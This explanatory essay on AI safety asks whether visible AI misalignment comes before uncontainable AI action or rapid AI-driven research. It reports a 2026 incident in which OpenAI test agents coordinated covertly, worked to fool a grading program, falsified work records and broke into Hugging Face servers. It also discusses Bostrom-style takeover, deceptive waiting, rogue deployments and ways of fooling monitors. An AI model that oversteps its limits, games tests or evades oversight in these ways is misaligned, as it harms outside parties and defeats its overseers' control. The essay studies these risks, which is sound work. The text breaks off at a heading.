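# Whether dangerous AI misalignment arrives before or after AI speeds up its own research

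## The three thresholds and why their order matters

AI systems may cross three thresholds, and the order in which they would do so is an open question in AI safety. They may misbehave in ways that people notice and recognise as misbehaviour. They may become able to act against their developers in ways that nobody can stop. And they may start to speed up the research that produces better AI. The order determines how long people have between the first clear warning and the point when a warning no longer helps.

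### Basic terms

A modern AI system runs on a *model*, a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers rather than on rules written by programmers. A *training run* sets those numbers. Computers feed the network huge amounts of text and practice tasks, and adjust the numbers slightly after each batch to improve the outputs. The largest runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Developers can keep improving a model afterwards with shorter rounds of training, and can run as many copies at once as their hardware allows.

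An *AI agent* takes a goal, such as finding out why a website is slow and fixing it, and works through the steps by itself, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. The agent reads files, writes and runs code, looks things up, checks the result and tries again if the result is bad. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable current models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. *AI R&D* is the research and engineering that produces more capable AI. It includes devising new training methods, writing code, running experiments, preparing data and monitoring training runs. Almost all of this work happens on a computer, so agents can take part in it.

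*Misalignment* means that an AI system competently pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Suppose a restaurant owner asks an agent to raise the restaurant's rating on a review site, and the agent posts forty glowing reviews under invented names. The rating goes up, but the owner wanted happier customers and would have rejected the fakes. It would be an ordinary error if the agent posted the wrong opening hours because it misread a file, and misuse if the owner had asked for the fake reviews. Misalignment requires neither malice nor consciousness. An agent that copied itself to outside computers because a shutdown would interrupt its task would be misaligned in the same sense, with much more at stake.

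### The three thresholds

The *visible-misbehavior threshold* is the point at which AI systems act on misalignment in ways that people recognise as misalignment. The *uncontainable-action threshold* is the point at which AI systems could act against their developers and withstand a determined effort to stop them. *Acceleration onset* is the point at which AI systems multiply the pace of AI progress by a stated factor, such as 2 or 10.

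Visible misbehavior depends on people as much as on machines. If nobody traces the fake reviews, or the owner traces them but blames a software glitch, the agent has misbehaved without crossing the threshold. Uncontainable action depends only on the system's ability. A system past that threshold might never resist anybody, and its developers might not know it could. Acceleration onset needs to be defined by a specific speedup, because a doubling of the pace of research and a tenfold increase could be years apart, and two people who both say that acceleration "comes first" may mean different moments.

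The calendar time between the visible-misbehavior threshold and the uncontainable-action threshold is the *warning window*. Everything people might do in response to a warning (find the cause, try a remedy, pass a law, agree to stop) has to fit into it.

### Two years or ten weeks

If researchers working without AI help would need two years to get from the first AI systems that people catch misbehaving to the first that nobody could stop, the capability gap between those systems is two years of *human-pace progress*. If AI contributes little to the research, closing the gap also takes two calendar years.

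Now suppose AI systems do so much of the research that progress runs ten times faster, a *progress multiplier* of 10. Chan and colleagues calculate that a year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The same gap would take about ten weeks to cross, because the warning window is the human-pace distance divided by the multiplier, as long as the multiplier holds steady. The systems at either end of the gap are as capable as before and the danger is as great, but the warning window is shorter. A stretch like this, in which a high multiplier packs years of human-pace progress into months or weeks, is a *compressed phase*.

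Two years is long enough for eight consecutive three-month training runs. A developer could catch a model misbehaving, work out why, train the next model differently, check whether the fix worked, and repeat the process several times. Ten weeks is too short for even one such run. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of the slow case a little, because a developer in a compressed phase wouldn't rely on three-month runs. Chan and colleagues mention two alternatives: repeatedly improving an existing model, and training that reaches a given capability with less computation. They also say that nobody knows how far either can go.

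A more serious objection is that AI systems that can speed up capabilities research could presumably speed up safety research too, so ten weeks would hold far more than ten weeks' worth of useful work. Chan and colleagues accept this possibility. But people would still think and make decisions at the same speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the events of 1925 to 2025 all happen within ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

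MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if everything sped up together, history would turn out the same. Problems arise when technology speeds up but human thought, conversation and institutional schedules don't. They compare this to a century of ordinary length in which everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. A safety team in a compressed phase would be in roughly that position. Its AI assistants might finish a year of experiments in five weeks, but people would still have to read the results, argue about them and decide whether to halt a product. They would also have to decide whether to trust the assistants, which might be misaligned. So AI help should let a safety team do more than ten weeks of ordinary work in ten weeks, but probably not two years' worth.

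### Where the question came from

People have worried about machines taking control since the early days of computer science. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, reports that Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. He based this on a description of how intelligent computers might learn and improve their abilities. The statistician I. J. Good added a more specific mechanism, in which machines design better machines.

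*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that retellings often drop. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

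Good's argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, in which case progress would slow down instead of speeding up. Chan and colleagues list such diminishing returns as one source of friction in the modern version of the idea, the *software intelligence explosion*, which is a self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress driven by software improvements alone. The other sources they list are shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take a long time whoever runs them. Software matters most in the near term because a better model can start work on the next one right away, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Good's argument also starts from a machine that beats everyone at everything. An AI system that writes most of a laboratory's code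 falls far short of that but could still speed up research, so acceleration onset can come well before anything Good would have called ultraintelligent.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned Good's mechanism into a four-phase takeover scenario. In the *pre-criticality* phase, scientists build a "seed AI" that can improve its own intelligence, although human programmers do most of the work at first. The *recursive self-improvement* phase starts when the seed AI becomes better at AI design than the programmers. Its capability then rises rapidly, and it acquires whatever skills it lacks, such as long-range planning, hacking or manipulating people. In the *covert preparation* phase, the AI is strongly superintelligent. It forms a robust plan, conceals its progress, acts cooperative and docile, and if necessary talks or hacks its way out of confinement. The *overt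 implementation* phase begins once it is strong enough that it no longer needs secrecy.

This is an extreme ordering of the three thresholds. Acceleration comes first and leads to the ability to defeat any human response. Misbehavior becomes visible last, when the AI no longer has a reason to hide it. People get no warning, because they learn that the system is misaligned only from an act they can't stop.

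Bostrom offered the sequence as an illustration and warned readers against fixating on its details. It assumes that there is a single superintelligence with no peers and that it wants power, a question he left to another chapter. His discussion of skills also leaves room for a different order. He lists six "superpowers", one of which is speeding up AI research, and allows that a system might have some without the others. Another is hacking, which he says lets a confined AI escape, steal money and seize computing power over the internet. *Superintelligence 8*, the notes of a 2014 online reading group on the book, adds that a skill counts as a superpower in his sense only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. But an AI system could presumably fall well short of that standard at hacking and still be very hard to shut down. If AI becomes good enough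 at hacking before it becomes good enough at research, uncontainable action can come before acceleration.

The reverse gap is also possible. The reading-group notes quote the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Davis pointed out that the brains of human ancestors grew for a long time before modern humans appeared, without bringing a spectacular gain in power. If he is right, research could speed up a great deal while the resulting systems remained stoppable for some time.

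Much of the later argument was about how sudden the self-improvement phase would be. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that it would probably be gradual, because somebody will always build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI first, and that version will already transform the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a defender of sudden takeoff, replied in an edited chat with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) that the slightly worse version might exist only hours earlier. He added that an AI able to hide only 95 percent of what its actions mean would take no suspicious actions, since it would expect to get caught.

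Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why takeoff speed matters. A gradual takeoff leaves time to test weaker systems and involve governments, while a sudden one requires safety methods that work without any trial and error. Takeoff speed is closely related to the order of the thresholds but doesn't determine it. Even perfectly smooth progress can pass a multiplier of 10 before anyone has caught an AI system doing something alarming. If Yudkowsky is right about concealment, early systems may show no warning signs, however gradually they arrive.

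Christiano and Yudkowsky had little to observe, and both relied on analogy. Christiano pointed to the Industrial Revolution and the steady improvement of chess engines, while Yudkowsky pointed to the atomic bomb and the short evolutionary step from chimpanzees to humans. Alexander concluded that AI can be compared to so many things that a person can get whatever answer they want.

In 2026 the question became partly empirical. Frontier developers began to publish figures on how much of their own R&D their AI systems carry out, and outside investigators examined incidents in which agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, treat both kinds of evidence as reasons for governments to act soon. They also describe the evidence as patchy, because companies choose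 which figures to release and keep private much of what would show an acceleration under way. There is also no agreed test for when an intelligence explosion has begun, and the paper leaves developing one to future work.

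## Visible misbehavior: what counts and what has been seen

AI systems cross the visible-misbehavior threshold only when four conditions hold. A system must be able to misbehave (ability) and do so (action), someone must notice (detection), and the people who examine the event must accept that it was misalignment and not just a fault (recognition). Some of these conditions can hold for weeks without the others. OpenAI staff noticed agents misbehaving three times between late May and early July 2026, and each time the work continued or soon resumed.

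### Ability, inclination and staged tests

Safety tests of AI often measure only a model's ability. For example, researchers ask a model to break into a practice network and record whether it succeeds. The result is little evidence of whether the model would break into anything without being asked.

A model's inclination to misbehave is harder to measure because it changes with circumstances. After its agents broke into another company's servers in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computers outside its assigned task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. The model is no less skilled in that setting. A low rate among customers is therefore weak evidence about how the same model behaves in a laboratory.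 Anyone who calls a model "aligned" ought to say under what conditions.

Researchers can also provoke misbehavior on purpose, for instance by leaving a password where an agent will find it. Such tests show what a model might do, but a sceptic can object that the researchers set up the situation to produce the misbehavior. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents for dangerous abilities, put little weight on artificial demonstrations of misalignment in the assessment that its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises. It relied more on incidents that companies had published or reported privately, and on cheating it had caught in its own evaluations.

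An event should count towards the threshold only if nobody set up the opportunity to misbehave as a test and its effects reach beyond the exercise. If effects inside a game were enough, an OpenAI agent would have crossed the threshold about a decade ago, when it learned to collect the same targets repeatedly in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the course. People saw the cheating and agreed on what had gone wrong, but they had no need to worry about what the agent would do next.

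### A system that waits

A system like the one in Bostrom's scenario, which hides its aims and acts docile until it can win, is an awkward case. It meets the ability condition and arguably the action condition too, since pretending is already a kind of misbehavior. But the pretense is detected too late to help, so the system crosses the visible-misbehavior and uncontainable-action thresholds on the same day, and there is no warning window.

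That is the right answer for a threshold meant to measure warning, because people in such a world would get none. But the threshold applies to AI systems in general, so a clumsier system could cross it while the patient one showed no misbehavior. People would then have a warning, but it would be unclear whether they could learn anything about patient systems from it.

Hubinger wrote *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* when GPT-3, a text generator that few people outside the field had used, was the most debated model. He expected future advanced AI systems to resemble one another closely. Training a model costs far more than running extra copies of it, so most organisations would rent or copy the first good one, and rivals who trained their own would imitate a method that had already worked. Early systems would also help to build later ones and might pass on their aims.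 If the first advanced system was deceptive and its developers missed this, its copies and similar systems could all hold back and then turn on people at the same moment, without a *warning shot*, a smaller failure that alerts people before a larger one.

A critic replied in the comments that Hubinger was implicitly assuming a jump in ability, from systems that can barely deceive anyone to systems that can coordinate a flawless betrayal. If ability grows gradually, trouble could show early in several ways. A misaligned system might attempt a betrayal and fail. A system about to be replaced by a newer model might gamble on a plan it expected to fail. A researcher might demonstrate the problem convincingly, or another AI system might expose it.

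Hubinger granted that similarity between systems would not prevent a researcher's demonstration, but he thought it would make the other warnings less likely. He argued that a coordinated betrayal is less likely to be botched than a solitary one, and that a system whose successor will probably share its aims has little reason to take risks. The critic didn't see why misaligned systems should share their aims, given how differently companies adapt their models for different jobs.

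Another participant defended Hubinger's conclusion without the assumption about similarity, by comparing the AI to a ship's crew. A captain probably won't see a failed mutiny before a successful one, because sailors who mean to mutiny keep quiet until morale is low enough, the captain is unpopular enough, and each of them knows that the others feel the same. Discontent can build smoothly for months, so the argument doesn't require a sudden jump. For AI, it depends on the order in which three skills arrive: seizing power, deceiving people, and judging whether an attempt to seize power would work. If deception and judgment come first, the first attempt will be one that is likely to succeed.

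The critic accepted the point of the mutiny case, that an AI system might take over the world without any earlier system having tried and failed. But he didn't think he could learn much about the future from this, since he had never counted on seeing failed takeovers. He expected smaller offences, such as a system persuading a company's chief executive to hand over money and then spending it on something else. People often deceive one another without being able to seize the world, and he saw no reason why AI systems should be different.

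His opponent answered that small offences get punished. The chief executive would try to recover the money and would switch the system off, so a system with long-range plans should avoid petty fraud as carefully as premature rebellion. He allowed an exception for a system that had a short-term aim, could achieve it before anyone noticed, and did not care what happened to it afterwards.

The critic also gave rough probabilities, assuming that AI ability would grow without jumps and that nobody would have solved the problem by the time AI systems could do the damage in question. He put the chance of minor harm, such as a cleaning robot knowingly sweeping dust under the rug, at 95 percent, acts comparable to crimes at 90 percent, major damage at 60 percent, and a failed attempt to take over the world at 20 percent.

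So both men could agree that failed takeovers need not come before a successful one. They disagreed mostly about whether misaligned systems would plan for the long term. A system that aims to take control can wait for its chance, but one trying to finish a task by this afternoon gains nothing by waiting, so its misbehavior should show up early and often.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI published a detailed account on 26 August. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published another the same day after spending six days at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

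The agents were taking ExploitGym, an 898-task test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the *flag*, as proof of success. Every agent was supposed to work alone in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off virtual computer with no internet connection. OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

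ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks use programs that can't be exploited through the intended weakness. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

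#### What the agents did and what they were after

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages for other agents on a shared service that supplied them with software. It posted a request for help. More than 50 agents joined in within hours, and by 13 July about 1,200 of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched had done so. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

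The agents solved their original problem almost at once by working out how to calculate the flag for any task without doing the task. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents could have submitted those flags and received full marks. But some agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grading program would also read the record of their work to check that they had used the intended weakness. The agents spent the following days trying to fool this program, although OpenAI's version of the test did not include it.

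Agents with different tasks formed large joint projects to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their own work or tamper with the grading. One agent with a large remaining budget sent out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, so that the rest could learn from the results. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to keep their promises.

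The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. Agents were looking there for records of earlier ExploitGym runs that would show how the grader worked. OpenAI's account puts more emphasis on looking up solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think the grader mattered more, because many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the public internet and shared them. The next day agents used previously unknown flaws in the platform's software to run their own commands on its servers.

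About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90 percent of those active on the board at its height. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

Investigators know a good deal about the agents' purposes from their *chain of thought*, the reasoning these models write out as they work. The agents wrote that they were trying to get better test results and to help the other agents do the same. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead anyway. Another stopped because it judged that it should not harm a real company's systems, then resumed when a fellow agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

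A few agents declined. One called the break-in "clearly unethical" and left it alone, and another objected to a plan to email a dataset's owner under false pretences. The agents that refused belonged to the same group as those that carried out the attack, and nearly all agents in that group ran on the same model.

Some of this can fairly be blamed on the test, in which OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, enormous budgets and a leaky sandbox. OpenAI calls that combination rare and unexpected. But the agents were still responsible for what they did, and the faulty test doesn't explain why an agent that had recognised an attack as unauthorised carried it out skilfully.

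OpenAI traces the inclination partly to training. Its researchers reviewed the chains of thought from one of the model's training runs and found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them for shortcuts. Some of these attempts earned rewards, which made the model more likely to try again. Serious cases of unauthorised messaging between agents also became more common during that run.

#### How long it went unnoticed

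The message board of 8 July was the second of its kind. Agents in training had started leaving notes for one another on 12 May, when one asked whether anybody had a file it couldn't find. OpenAI's report lists several times when somebody saw part of what was happening.

| Date (2026) | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance escaped the leaders who later ran the security response |
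| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's internal network | On-call staff traced the scanning to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared software service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken in | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
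| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Staff began to investigate, with no reason yet to think of Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored | The two companies compared notes, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July |

OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible nine days after the first command on a Hugging Face server and 69 days after the first note. In late June, staff knew about the message board, the scanning and the test that connected them, but they treated it all as normal activity for a hacking test.

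Much of the attack ended by luck around 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some unrelated process killed the agents, but don't know. Hugging Face shut out most of the rest on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own systems and kept going for another six days, until they had administrator access to a research computing cluster. On 19 July some of them, running on a different research model, got back into the shared service with keys that earlier agents had left in it.

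People deliberately ended it only after the alert that day. OpenAI halted the tests and blocked ExploitGym from running. Its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and rebuilt the compromised systems. The company had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July.

The delay had little to do with cunning by the agents. OpenAI has monitoring software that reads chains of thought and flags alarming ones, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be too optimistic, since the company improved the monitors afterwards with the incident in mind. Still, people could have read the agents' plans in plain English for days.

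At least a fifth of the agents whose records the investigators studied showed an interest in falsifying those records, and in about 7 percent of the records an agent succeeded in disguising some action. The disguises the investigators found were small experiments. In every case they saw, the agent's written reasoning was about fooling the grading program, which it expected to be its observer, and never about fooling people.

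The numbers of agents and messages are fairly secure, but statements about how often agents had a given motive deserve more caution. The evidence ran to about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long or close to it, so Wijk and colleagues had to hand most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

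### Motives, and whether people can keep seeing them

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR sorted known incidents by two measures. *Overreach* is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox. *Deceptiveness* is how much it did to escape notice, for example by lying or erasing evidence. On hard tasks, agents routinely overreached and deceived, sometimes egregiously, to complete the task or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action for the more worrying purpose of gaining long-term power.

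The later Hugging Face incident makes that distinction a little less clear. The agents collected passwords, administrator accounts and control of other people's servers, which a power-seeking agent would also collect. Some stopped mentioning their own tasks and gathered whatever might be useful to the group. But they did it to pass a test, and when Hugging Face cancelled their access, the agents whose reasoning the investigators quote mostly reported this to the board or waited for the service to come back. Nobody has established how much further the agents would have gone in other circumstances, and the investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question.

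These findings bear on the mutiny argument, which depends on deception and self-assessment arriving before the ability to do serious harm. In the spring of 2026, METR found roughly the reverse. Agents could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent. The July agents fit that description, since they were able to break into a well-defended company but planned the break-in on a noticeboard.

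Hubinger's expectation about cooperation has held up better. Copies of one model that were supposed to be strangers found each other, trusted each other and divided up the work within days, without being told to. They also quarrelled, overwrote each other's files and ignored requests to pause, so what has been observed is still some way from the united, disciplined betrayal he feared. The critic was right about smaller failures. He had given a 90 percent chance to acts comparable to crimes, and breaking into a company's servers fits that category.

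The next failure may not be as easy to see, because detection in 2026 depended heavily on readable chains of thought. A METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and managed to disable or fool the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR concluded that current models would find this very hard, because monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. That argument holds only while models plan in writing and write down their real plans.

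A developer could lose that advantage by accident. Suppose a company penalises a model during training for taking shortcuts, and by mistake the penalty also applies to what the model writes in its chain of thought. The model can then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. If it mostly learned to stop mentioning them, fewer shortcuts would appear in its chain of thought while the real number hardly changed. Anyone who judged the training by the chain of thought alone would overestimate how well it had worked.

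The visible-misbehavior threshold is easier to reverse than the other two. A system that can withstand every effort to stop it is unlikely to lose that ability, but people can lose sight of misbehavior they used to see, either because models get better at hiding it or because developers train the evidence away. If that happened after the threshold was crossed, the earlier warning would still be valid, but people would have trouble telling whether their remedies were working.

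### Dates for the four conditions

The ability and action conditions were met first. METR's assessment covered February and March 2026, so by then agents could already overreach and deceive during hard tasks, and were doing so. For the more serious act of breaking into computers without permission, a reasonable date is 26 May, when OpenAI's agents first exploited a flaw in the shared service to reach the internet. By 11 July, agents were attacking an outside company.

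Detection is harder to date because people saw different parts of what happened. OpenAI staff saw the message board in late May, and Hugging Face saw an intruder by mid-July. If detection means somebody knew both what had happened and that AI agents had done it, the date is 20 July.

The people closest to the incident quickly recognized its significance. By 24 July, as rival executives pressed for details, an OpenAI spokesperson was calling it unprecedented and an important moment for AI safety, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, described it as the first cyber attack by autonomous agents, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. On 26 August OpenAI called its models' actions misaligned and the incident a "warning shot". The independent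 investigators, who had read the agents' reasoning, also treated it as a misalignment incident.

Not everyone agreed. The security expert Marcus Hutchins thought OpenAI's announcement was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", as he told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. His complaint was about the company's reasons for speaking, and it is compatible with everything the investigators found. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained instead that few people seemed ready to face what the incident implied. Recognition by experts may be enough to start research on a remedy, but a law or an international agreement would need much wider recognition, and it is unclear when that might happen.

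By a lenient standard, AI systems crossed the visible-misbehavior threshold in May 2026, when METR published its catalogue of agents that had cheated and deceived on hard tasks. By a stricter standard, which requires harm to outsiders and an explanation that both the developer and independent investigators accept, they crossed it on 26 August 2026. The stricter date is better for measuring the warning window, because after it nobody could seriously dismiss the July break-in as a glitch. Neither date applies to the patient, power-seeking system in the mutiny analogy. Nobody has caught such a system in real use, but that would be true whether none existed or one was good enough at waiting.

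## Uncontainable action: what counts and how near it is

OpenAI's staff stopped the company's agents within days of finding out that they had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents had misbehaved visibly, but they were containable, partly because they ran on OpenAI's computers, where staff could halt the tests, and wrote down their plans in plain English. Similar agents at a less watchful company, or with a copy of themselves running elsewhere, might have lasted much longer.

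### Uncontainable by whom?

How well an AI system would withstand a shutdown depends on who is attempting it and with what tools. Any measurement has to specify both, and so does any claim that a model is "uncontainable". Suppose fifty agents start copying themselves across a company's computers on a Friday night. If the company has software monitoring every agent's reasoning and an engineer on call, somebody may switch them off before midnight, but if it has neither, the agents may still be running on Monday.

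The threshold can move while the model stays the same. Better safeguards raise it, and giving the agent more access lowers it. An agent that already holds the passwords to a company's servers has fewer barriers to break through, and agents that do real engineering work need a lot of passwords. The threshold also depends on the defenders' attention as well as their skill. In late June, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue.

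A developer can improve its containment fairly quickly. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a later model, describes monitoring the full record of what its agents do, including their chains of thought, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff may use it internally. No such monitoring ran on the July tests. If the new measures work as described, GPT-6 Astra is harder to contain only to the extent that its abilities have outgrown them. Handing more of a company's research to agents makes containment more difficult.

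The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* includes this relation in its definition. It counts control as lost when a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. Its warning scale, which runs from 0 to 5, is less useful for judging how close that point is. Levels 1 to 4 mostly track how often people have seen worrying behaviour and how serious it was, and only level 5 describes control measures failing. The July attack involved concealment and real harm, both of which belong to level 4, yet OpenAI ended it by halting some tests.

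### Four grades

A scale for uncontainability should rank the opposition that an AI system could survive.

| Grade | Who is trying to stop the AI systems | What the systems would have to manage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a small rogue deployment | Nobody yet, beyond routine safeguards | Run without permission for a while before anyone notices |
| Surviving an investigation by the developer | The developer, searching hard and treating shutdown as urgent | Stay hidden, or come back faster than staff can remove them |
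| Surviving outside the developer's computers | The developer, other companies, police and governments | Keep a copy running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Overpowering society | Everybody, including armies | Prevail against any organised human response |

A *rogue deployment* is a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It can be small, and the agents may not need to outwit anyone. For example, an agent left unmonitored over a weekend to fix software bugs might use idle computers to launch three copies of itself on a project nobody asked for.

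A rogue deployment is harder to sustain once staff suspect something, because they search the records, change passwords and close down anything they can't explain. If it survives this, the developer can still turn off all of its own computers that the agents could be using. That would be very expensive and cut off customers, and a manager would have to be convinced it was necessary, but it would work as long as the agents weren't also running elsewhere.

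If a developer deletes its copy of a model, any copy running elsewhere is unaffected. Anyone who has the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, and enough suitable hardware can run it.

This is the most natural place for the uncontainable-action threshold, because a determined effort to stop a system would surely include switching off the developer's own machines. Someone who doubts that a company would switch off its machines on a suspicion has good reason to put the threshold earlier, at the point where a system can survive an investigation. A hidden deployment could also do lasting damage before anyone found it, for example by interfering with the training of the next model.

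The grades don't have to arrive in order. A system that copied its weights out in a single evening would not need to survive an investigation by its developer. Surviving is also very different from overpowering society, which rats have not done even though people have failed to get rid of them for thousands of years.

Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for clickbait headlines and obscures the important issues. He has a point about the headlines, but none of the four grades assumes that an agent is rebellious. An agent that keeps running without permission because this helps it finish a spreadsheet counts just as much as one that wants to be free.

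### Neither superintelligence nor self-sufficiency

An AI system could be uncontainable while falling far short of Good's ultraintelligent machine. Computer worms, which are simple programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have no intelligence, yet they can stay in circulation for years after people learn how to remove them. An AI agent could also change its approach when the defenders change theirs. That requires skill at hacking and avoiding attention, and enough copies to survive losing some, but not brilliance at physics or diplomacy.

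One test of economic self-sufficiency is how much an industry's output would fall if every human left it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the July attack, writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, which uses this test in a post on milestones. In farming, output would fall by 100 percent today, because the tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle. The post names three points on the way to full automation. *Adequacy* is when machines could first produce anything by themselves, however badly. *Parity* is when losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people. *Supremacy* is when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached this point, since a human partner adds nothing to a strong chess program.

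Cotra applies the three points to AI research and to AI production, meaning everything physical that AI depends on, such as chips, the factories that make them, and power plants. She thought adequacy in research was very close and might already have been reached unnoticed, since nobody would hand research over to AI systems that could barely do it. She expected the production milestones later, because AI systems would first have to learn mining, electrical engineering, manufacturing and the control of robots.

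The far end is AI production supremacy. By then, she argues, AI systems would beat people at any physical task with a measurable outcome, armies would be wholly automated, and taking over the world would be trivial for AI systems that tried to. She places this well past the point where AI is barely self-sufficient.

But the ability to overpower society might come sooner, and the lower grades almost certainly would. A copy of a model running on stolen computers needs people to keep the power stations going, but people could exploit this only by cutting off their own power as well. Even a takeover might not require self-sufficiency, since rulers have always depended on farmers without being at their mercy. The better reason to take comfort from dependence is that an AI system that needs chip factories has a strong motive not to wreck the society that runs them. That motive might last a long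 time, but it wouldn't help anyone switch the system off. A government that didn't worry about containment until robots started building chip factories would probably be too late.

### What METR found in the spring

METR assessed agents inside four frontier developers from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sorts the evidence into means (what harmful things the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment.

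METR was judging what could plausibly happen and had not caught a rogue deployment in progress. The July agents then came close to being an example. OpenAI had launched them, so they weren't running entirely without permission, but for days they did work that nobody there had approved.

METR also concluded that agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or make one that would withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down. This fits the weaknesses METR had found in stealth and strategic judgment. It also fits the models' need to reason in writing on hard tasks, because monitors could read that reasoning. In spring 2026, then, agents had plausibly reached the lowest grade but had not reached the next.

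The finding that they fell short warrants more caution than the finding that they could get started. The four companies could leave the exercise silently and could remove or anonymise their own non-public information. METR admits that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. The companies had no power to approve the public report, and METR stands by its conclusions, but any distortion from these arrangements would most likely make the companies look safer than they were.

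METR's staff also expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to "increase substantially in the coming months", and they tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### Low risk, for a worrying reason

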